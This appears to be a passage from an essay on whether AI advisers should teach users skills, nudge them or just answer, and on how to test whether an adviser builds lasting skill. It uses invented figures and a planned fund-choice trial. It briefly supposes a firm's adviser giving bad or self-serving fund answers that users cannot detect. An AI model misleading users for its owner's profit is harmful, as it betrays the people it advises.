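A designer can estimate how many later decisions are needed to make a lesson worthwhile. Suppose the lesson takes *T* minutes, and each minute of the user's time is worth *c*. A share *s* of users keep the skill, which improves each later decision by *g*, after subtracting the time it takes to use. Over *n* decisions, the average benefit of teaching is

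*nsg* − *cT*

The alternative is to ask the adviser each time. An answer improves the decision by *a* and takes *t* minutes to get, so it is worth *a* − *ct*. It is available with probability *q*, because the user may be offline, in a hurry, or unaware that they should ask. Over *n* decisions, the average benefit of answers is

*nq*(*a* − *ct*)

Teaching is better when the first amount is larger than the second, which means that

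*n* > *cT* / (*sg* − *q*(*a* − *ct*))

This works only if the denominator is positive. If it is zero or negative, giving answers helps at least as much per decision as teaching does, so teaching never makes up for the time the lesson takes.

In this example with invented figures, a minute of the user's time is worth 1 unit (*c* = 1), the lesson takes 90 minutes (*T* = 90), and 60% of users keep the skill (*s* = 0.6). The skill improves a decision by 20 units (*g* = 20). An answer improves it by 22 units (*a* = 22) but takes 2 minutes to get (*t* = 2), so its net benefit is also 20 units.

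| Chance that an answer is available | Average gain per decision from teaching | Average gain per decision from answers | Teaching pays after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 4 | About 11 decisions |
| 0.5 | 12 | 10 | 45 decisions |
| 0.9 | 12 | 18 | Never |

If answers are available half the time, a clinician who sees two possible sepsis cases a week would reach 45 decisions in about five months, while a saver who chooses a pension fund every ten years would need 450 years.

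If the saver could learn to compare fees in 5 minutes instead of 90, and the other figures stayed the same, teaching would be worth the time from the third decision.

The threshold of 45 decisions is sensitive to small changes, though. If 55% of users kept the skill instead of 60%, it would double to 90. At 50%, teaching would never be worth the time. If refreshers take away an average of 1 unit per decision, the advantage of teaching falls from 2 units to 1, and the threshold again doubles to 90. Most designers don't know their retention rate this precisely, so they should trust the rule only when the expected number of decisions is far from the threshold.

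### What the rule leaves out

An AI adviser on a phone is available most of the time, so *q* may well be close to 0.9. According to the rule, it should then answer rather than teach. The case for teaching therefore depends on factors the rule leaves out, above all the user's ability to notice a bad adviser.

The rule assumes that everyone knows how good the answers are and that their quality never changes. But a firm can change an adviser's instructions overnight, and the Bayreuth experiment showed how much harm bad instructions can do.

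Suppose one answer in five leaves the user 22 units worse off instead of 22 units better off. The average gain from an answer falls to 0.8 × 22 − 0.2 × 22 = 13.2 units, or 11.2 after subtracting 2 units for the time it takes. With answers available 90% of the time, teaching is worth the time after about 47 decisions instead of never. But the user doesn't know that one answer in five is bad, and a firm that profits from those answers is unlikely to tell them.

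A user with the skill can check whether an adviser gives bad answers. A random sample can be enough, and checking every answer would take away most of the benefit of having an adviser. If one answer in five is bad, a random sample of ten has an 89% chance of including at least one bad answer (1 − 0.8¹⁰). After finding one, the user could stop trusting the adviser for hundreds of later decisions. This assumes that the user can recognise a bad answer, but financial literacy gave modest protection in the Bayreuth experiment, which suggests that many users couldn't.

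The rule also treats teaching and answering as alternatives, but most people could have both. Someone who learns the skill can still ask for answers and use the skill only when none is available. In the example, if answers are available 90% of the time, the skill adds 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 units per decision, so the lesson is worth the time after 75 decisions, even if the adviser is completely honest.

Firms may have a reason to avoid teaching even when it would be worthwhile. Hertwig mentions a game-theoretic analysis he did with Ryall, in which policymakers can either exploit a bias or train people out of it. They may choose not to train people, even when training is in everyone's immediate interest, so that they can use the bias later. Hertwig says it is unclear how far this applies to real policymakers. The same motive seems at least as plausible for a company that sells financial products,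 since customers who can compare fees are harder to steer towards expensive funds.

### Published conditions for choosing

Hertwig also compares boosts and nudges by considering the effort of making decisions separately from the harm of making mistakes. A default saves people the effort of deciding, but it causes mistakes when the designer knows what suits the average person but not each individual. He expects boosts to reduce such mistakes and perhaps eliminate them, because only people who want a skill will adopt it. This is too optimistic, because people can want a skill, learn it and then use it in the wrong place, as some learners did after training with the AI planning tutor.

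He gives policymakers six rules, which in short are:

1. Nudge if people lack the ability or motivation to learn.
2. Boost if people's goals are unknown, vary widely or conflict.
3. Avoid nudges that work only if people don't notice them.
4. Boost if governments or companies may not have people's interests at heart.
5. Boost if the effects should last and carry over to other situations.
6. If one approach could have serious side effects, consider the other.

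Hertwig treats the first four as requirements, so no other advantage can make up for failing them. The last two are factors to weigh against drawbacks.

Cancer screening is an example of the second rule. Tests differ in how reliable they are and in what treatment can follow, so a well-informed person might accept screening for bowel cancer but decline it for prostate cancer. A nudge towards every test would be wrong for that person. An AI adviser has an advantage over a government here because it can ask users what they want. But users may not know yet, and Hertwig says they may need clear information and the skill to understand it in order to decide.

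School canteens illustrate the fifth rule. A canteen can put the salad where students will see it, but it can't control the shops they pass on the way home. Students could use a simple rule for choosing food in both places. The canteen also illustrates the sixth rule, since students who eat salad at lunch may feel entitled to more snacks later. Hertwig offers this as a possibility and accepts that boosts could also have side effects.

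The 2025 review by Herzog and Hertwig turns these ideas into a checklist. Boosting requires people who are able and motivated to learn. For nudging, the checklist asks whether:

- people's goals are uncertain
- their goals vary or conflict
- the nudge has to be hidden to work
- its designers or the government may not be benevolent
- companies can create harmful environments
- the effects need to last and carry over

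According to Herzog and Hertwig, a single "yes" makes nudging questionable.

This checklist is much stricter than the 2017 rules, which treated lasting effects only as something to weigh against drawbacks. It is too strict to be useful. Companies can nearly always create harmful environments, so anyone who applied it literally would doubt nearly every nudge, even a reminder to take medicine. It would be more sensible to ask whether the company behind a given nudge gains from it at the user's expense.

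Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues ask the narrower question of when each approach will work. They set ethics aside and assume the policymaker means well. For a nudge to work, people have to respond to it predictably and in similar ways, and they mustn't adapt to it over time in ways that undo its effect. For a boost to work, the skill has to be simple enough to teach, and people have to want it, know when to use it, and have the time and money to do so.

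When a pension plan raised its default contribution from 3% to 6% of pay, about twice as many new employees contributed exactly 6%, but the average contribution fell from 6.88% to 6.31%. The share contributing more than 7% fell from 41% to 30%, and the share contributing less than 3% rose from 5% to 15%. Anyone who looked only at how many people accepted the new default would have missed the drop in the average. The employees before and after the change joined at different times, so the default may not explain all of these differences.

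Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues think boosts are less likely to wear off, because people practise the skill each time they use it. That is reasonable only for skills people use often.

Sometimes people are in no state to learn. Medical Xpress' *Behavioral 'nudges' offer a cost-effective policy tool* (2017) suggests that nudges may be especially useful when people are busy or tired. An adviser could nudge a tired clinician during a night shift and offer the lesson the next day.

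### Who has the time to learn

Lessons take effort, so they can widen the gap between people who are already doing well and everyone else. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development warns that people from poorer backgrounds often have fewer resources for boosts that take a lot of time. Herzog and Hertwig add that the risk depends on the boost. Almost any driver can learn to open the car door with the hand farther from it, which makes them turn and look for cyclists, but a decision tree or a maths story is more demanding.

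BIT's experiment gives weak evidence of this problem. In the final sample, 50% of people with the questioning chatbot had used a language model before, compared with 42% of those without AI, probably because people who weren't used to chatbots were more likely to give up. The groups differed much less in education and income, so the experiment doesn't show that poorer people dropped out more.

The break-even rule could make inequality worse. Suppose answers are available half the time, and 80% of university graduates keep the skill, compared with 40% of people who left school early. With the other invented figures unchanged, teaching becomes worth the time after 15 decisions for graduates, but never for early school leavers. A designer who followed the rule would teach graduates and give early school leavers only answers, which would leave early school leavers less able than graduates to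 notice if those answers got worse.

A designer should try a simpler lesson before giving up on teaching. If it raised the share of learners who kept the skill from 40% to 60%, teaching would be worth the time after 45 decisions instead of never. Such an improvement is plausible because the Dominican owners with the worst financial habits gained most from simple rules. An employer or a school can also set aside time for learning, so that people with two jobs or small children don't have to find it in the evening.

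Nudging doesn't avoid inequality either. Herzog and Hertwig point out that opting out also takes some thought and motivation. If less educated or poorer people are more likely to go along with a nudge, they benefit less from the freedom to refuse it, and a bad nudge harms them most. An AI adviser should therefore give equally good answers to people who decline the lesson.

### Teach, nudge or answer

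The table gives a starting point for some common situations. When more than one row applies, urgency should come first, because a lesson can usually wait.

| Situation | What the adviser should do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay is dangerous | Answer now and offer to teach later | A patient who may have sepsis |
| The decision is rare and the lesson is long | Answer, and show how to check the answer | Choosing a pension fund |
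| Nearly everyone wants the same thing but puts it off | Nudge openly and make it easy to opt out | Joining a pension plan |
| The decision is frequent and the lesson is short | Teach | Keeping business and household cash apart |
| People's goals differ or conflict | Explain the options neutrally, and teach if the user has time | Cancer screening |
| The adviser's owner profits from one of the options | Teach with material from an independent source, and don't rely on teaching alone | A bank's chatbot comparing funds |
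| The user doesn't want to learn | Answer, and keep the lesson available | A saver in a hurry |

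## How to test whether an adviser builds skill

The break-even rule depends on how many users keep a skill, and designers can find that out only by watching people decide without the adviser. Herzog and Hertwig want researchers to measure how long boosts' effects last, compare different interventions in the same trial, and show that boosts work outside the laboratory. Where possible, they want trials to measure changes in competence as well as behaviour.

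### A trial with four groups

The choice between two index funds suits such a trial because researchers can calculate the right answer. Fund A is better for payments below about 67 units, and fund B is better for larger ones. The researchers would randomly assign savers to four groups:

| Group | What savers get besides the list of fees |
|---|---|
| No advice | Nothing |
| Recommendation | The name of the fund that suits their payments |
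| Nudge | Fund A already selected |
| Boost | A lesson on combining the two fees, with practice |

The three advisers should run on the same AI model with different instructions. If a newer model taught the lesson and an older one gave the recommendations, nobody could tell whether the lesson or the model caused the difference in results. The What Works Clearinghouse, which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, calls this a confounding factor and rejects any finding that has one. The most common case is a study with only one teacher or school in one of its groups. The Dutch hand-hygiene trial has the same problem, because each kind of poster went up in a single ward.

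The researchers would record four outcomes:

- choices with the adviser's help
- later choices without help
- choices on a changed problem, also without help
- time spent on the lesson and on each decision

The recommendation group should do best while the adviser is available, because these savers only have to follow its recommendations. Once the adviser is removed, only the boost group should still do better than the group that never had advice.

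For the changed problem, the researchers could add a charge of 20 units for closing fund B. Ignoring growth, someone who pays in 100 units six times would then have 6 × (100 − 6) × 0.97 − 20 = 527 units in fund B and 6 × (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 535 in fund A. Fund A is now better, but the original rule still favours B. A saver who understands why the rule works can adjust it, while one who has only memorised it will wrongly choose B. Savers should get no hint that the lesson is relevant, unlike the participants in the planning tutor's road-trip test, who were given one beforehand.

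Caballero and Ploner (2022) provide a precedent for much of this. They compared a nudge-like and a boost-like intervention on an energy management task, then repeated the experiment with the same people after removing both. They also recruited people with relatively high and low incomes, and found that income significantly affected performance. A trial of an adviser should therefore check whether the lesson works for poorer users too.

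The trial would have to be fairly large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in good choices from 50% to 60%, it needs about 385 people in each of four groups, or 1,540 in all. If only 65% of participants return for the last test, it has to start with nearly 2,400. Herzog and Hertwig suggest that researchers share the cost of long studies by working in larger teams.

### Taking the adviser away

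Suppose every saver makes small payments, so fund A is right for all of them, and the nudge and the lesson both raise the share of good choices from 50% to 70%. If savers have the adviser at every decision, both groups could stay at 70% for years. The fading effect that distinguishes a nudge from a lesson begins only when the nudge stops, so a trial that never removes the adviser can't detect it.

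Byrne, Goette and colleagues (2023), in *How nudges create habits*, observed this pattern in a field experiment. The nudges worked immediately, and their effect stayed constant while they continued, then decayed gradually after they stopped. A company could therefore collect years of data from people using its adviser and still not know whether those people had learned anything.

Researchers can test whether an adviser builds skill by taking it away from some users at random. Allcott and Rogers (2012), in *The Short Run and Long Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, studied a programme that mailed households reports comparing their energy use with other households'. After two years, the programme stopped sending reports to some randomly chosen households, and the researchers tracked their electricity use for two more years.

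In the fund trial, the researchers could let half of each adviser group keep its adviser and remove it for the rest. The share of the effect that remains is then

(*lost* − *never*) / (*kept* − *never*)

where each term is the percentage of good choices among savers who lost the adviser, never had it, or kept it. If these are 55%, 50% and 70%, a quarter of the effect remains (5/20). The savers who never had an adviser are necessary because people can improve through practice alone.

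A lasting effect may not come from skill. Brandon, Ferraro and colleagues (2026) used data from 38 field experiments on a nudge to save energy and compared homes after the original residents had moved out. Half of the energy reduction remained, which is consistent with the residents having adopted more efficient technology. The remaining reduction can't have come from the residents' skill, because they no longer lived there. Similarly, a saver's money may stay in a good fund for years because the adviser once selected it. To test for skill, people therefore have to make a new decision with no option already selected for them.

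Researchers also have to make sure that people are deciding without help. BIT asked its participants whether they had used a search engine or other outside help, and the groups differed more in their answers than in any of the background characteristics it compared. Someone who loses access to the trial's adviser can open another chatbot. A supervised test would prevent this, though it would cost more and might deter some participants.

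### Giving people opposite goals

Because a boost should serve people's own goals, the most direct test is to vary those goals. The researchers could ask half of the savers in each group to plan for payments of 45 units, for which fund A is the right choice, and the other half to plan for payments of 100, for which fund B is. A nudge should move both halves towards the same fund, while a boost should move each half towards the fund that suits its goal.

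The figures here are invented:

| Group | Choose A when A is right | Choose A when B is right | All choices that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Nudge towards A | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Boost | 75% | 25% | 75% |

With the nudge, 70% of the savers who should choose A get it right, but only 30% of those who should choose B do, so 50% get it right overall. With the boost, 75% of each half get it right.

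A designer who measured only the share of people who chose fund A would reach the opposite conclusion, because the nudge raised that share from 50% to 70% while the boost left it at 50% overall. If every saver in the trial had needed fund A, the nudge and the boost would have looked almost equally good, at 70% and 75%.

The same two percentages can measure steering and skill separately. Let *a* be the percentage of people who choose A when A is right, and *b* the percentage who choose A when B is right. If each fund is right for half the people, the average of *a* and *b* measures how strongly the group leans towards fund A, and *a* − *b* measures how much people's choices depend on their goals. The percentage of right choices is 50 + (*a* − *b*)/2. An adviser that produces 85% and 45% does some of both. It pushes people 15 points from an even split towards fund A, but 70% of their choices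 are right.

Real people rarely start at 50%. The unadvised savers in the Bayreuth experiment leaned heavily towards fund B, whichever fund was right for them. So advised people should always be compared with a group that got no advice.

A recommendation tailored to each saver also passes this test, and may well beat the boost, without teaching the saver anything. The researchers should therefore remove the adviser, swap the savers' goals, and repeat the test. A saver who followed good advice to choose fund A for payments of 45 units would now have to choose a fund for payments of 100, and would get it wrong if they remembered only "choose A".

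When researchers assign people a goal, they know the right answer, but people may not care much about a goal somebody else gave them. For a decision such as cancer screening, researchers could instead ask people what matters to them, then check whether the adviser brings their choices closer to it. They would have to ask before the adviser says anything, because an adviser can also change what people say they want.

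Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff expect the effects of a boost to last only if the behaviour fits the person's values. Someone might learn to compare fees well and still decide not to invest. A trial that measured only investing would count this as a failure, but researchers could detect the skill by giving the person a problem with an assigned goal.

### When people drop out

Lessons take effort, so more people quit them, which can make a useless lesson look successful. Suppose 94% of people without advice finish a trial, compared with 65% of those given a lesson, matching the rates for no AI and the questioning chatbot in BIT's experiment. If 50% of the finishers without advice choose well and 60% of those with the lesson do, the lesson seems to have added 10 percentage points.

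| Out of every 100 people who start | No advice | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Finish | 94 | 65 |
| Finish and choose well | 47 | 39 |
| Would choose well if every dropout chose badly | 47 | 39 |
| Would choose well if every dropout chose well | 53 | 74 |

In the worst case for the lesson, everyone who dropped out of the lesson group would have chosen badly and everyone who dropped out of the other group would have chosen well, a difference of 39 − 53 = −14 points. In the best case, the reverse would be true, and the difference would be 74 − 47 = +27 points. The true effect could be anywhere in that range, even before allowing for chance.

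Dropout can produce a false success even without an extreme case. If 11 of the 35 people who quit the lesson and 3 of the 6 who quit the other group would have chosen well, the success rate in both groups would be exactly 50%. The lesson would have taught nobody anything and only driven away people who found the problem hard. This is plausible, since BIT's finishers were younger on average than its dropouts and more likely to have above-median incomes.

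Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start, but according to the What Works Clearinghouse, they must also be similar at follow-up. It looks at both the overall dropout rate and the difference between the groups. With BIT's completion rates and equal groups, only about 20% of people would drop out overall, but the groups' dropout rates would differ by 29 percentage points. The HHS Office of Population Affairs (2023), part of the US health department, warns that comparing only the people who remain can confuse a programme's effect with differences that existed before it.

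BIT checked its results with a method adapted from the economist David Lee. The method assumes that anyone who would finish the lesson would also finish without it, and it estimates the lesson's effect on only those people. The no-advice group has 94 finishers, but only 65 of them would have finished the lesson, so the researchers have to remove 29. If all 29 chose badly, 47 of the remaining 65 chose well (72%), and the lesson lowered the share who chose well by 12 points. If all 29 chose well, only 18 of the remaining 65 did (28%), and the lesson raised that share by 32 points. Even with the extra assumption, the results don't show whether the lesson helped or harmed.

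A better solution is to test the people who quit. Someone can abandon a lesson after two minutes and still answer a few questions three months later, especially if the researchers pay people to take the test instead of the lesson. The researchers should count those who quit as part of the boost group, because a designer needs to know what happens when an adviser offers the lesson to everyone. If 95% of both groups took the test and the success rates were still 50% and 60%, the true difference would be between 4.5 and 14.5 points, which would be good evidence that the lesson helps.

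### Misleading tests

Testing people on the problems they practised can easily produce an impressive result. The What Works Clearinghouse calls a test overaligned if it gives one group an unfair advantage, for example by using reading materials that only that group has seen. It makes an exception for content that people have to be taught, such as the alphabet. It is therefore fair to test whether savers can combine two fees, but the test shouldn't reuse the fees from the lesson or a layout that only the boost group has practised with.

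The What Works Clearinghouse also never counts a test as independent if the developer created it to accompany the programme being evaluated. An AI company that writes the exam for its own tutor could easily produce an inflated score without meaning to. The Clearinghouse's *Study Review Protocol* (2025) keeps these standards in use for all new reviews.

People can become more confident without becoming more skilled, as the boosted students in the dormitory trial did when their confidence rose but their quiz marks didn't. Herzog and Hertwig describe a more convincing study of short videos about manipulation techniques, such as scapegoating. The videos made people more confident that they could spot manipulation, and better at spotting it and at telling trustworthy content from untrustworthy content. The last measure matters because someone who had only become suspicious of everything would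 fail it.

Asking savers how sure they are of each answer is still worthwhile. If they are 90% sure on average but right only 60% of the time, the lesson may have made them less likely to ask for advice they need.

People can remember information without being able to use it. A quiz on what "management fee" means tests vocabulary, and a saver could get full marks and still choose the wrong fund. The Clearinghouse requires a test to measure what it claims to, and gives a similar example of a reading comprehension test that fails because it measures only fluency.

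People can also understand something and not act on it. Herzog and Hertwig describe a randomised trial in which patients with chronic pain saw either a simulation that let them experience the risks of opioids or a box of facts. Both formats improved patients' understanding of the risks, but nine months later those who had seen the simulation were more likely to have reduced or stopped their opioid use. A quiz alone might not have shown this difference. However, taking fewer opioids isn't right for every patient, so the behaviour alone wouldn't prove that the simulation led to better decisions.

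A trial should include a decision that doesn't look like a test. Herzog and Hertwig note that doctors who learn a simple decision tree in a controlled setting may not use it in practice. Similarly, savers could compare fees correctly when a researcher asks them to, but never look at the fees when they open a real account.

A short follow-up can make a nudge look like a boost. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions*, the published version of Allcott and Rogers' study, found that the effect of the energy reports faded by only 10% to 20% a year. At that rate, about 95% to 97% of it would remain after three months. Byrne and colleagues found that effects decay more slowly the longer people have had the nudge, so an adviser that people have used for two years needs a longer follow-up than one they tried for an afternoon.

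The timing of the follow-up should also match how often people face the decision. For a decision as rare as choosing a pension fund, nobody is likely to run a long enough trial, so researchers would have to test savers several times over a year or two and estimate how quickly the skill fades. Each test should go to a different random subset of the savers, because taking a test is also practice.
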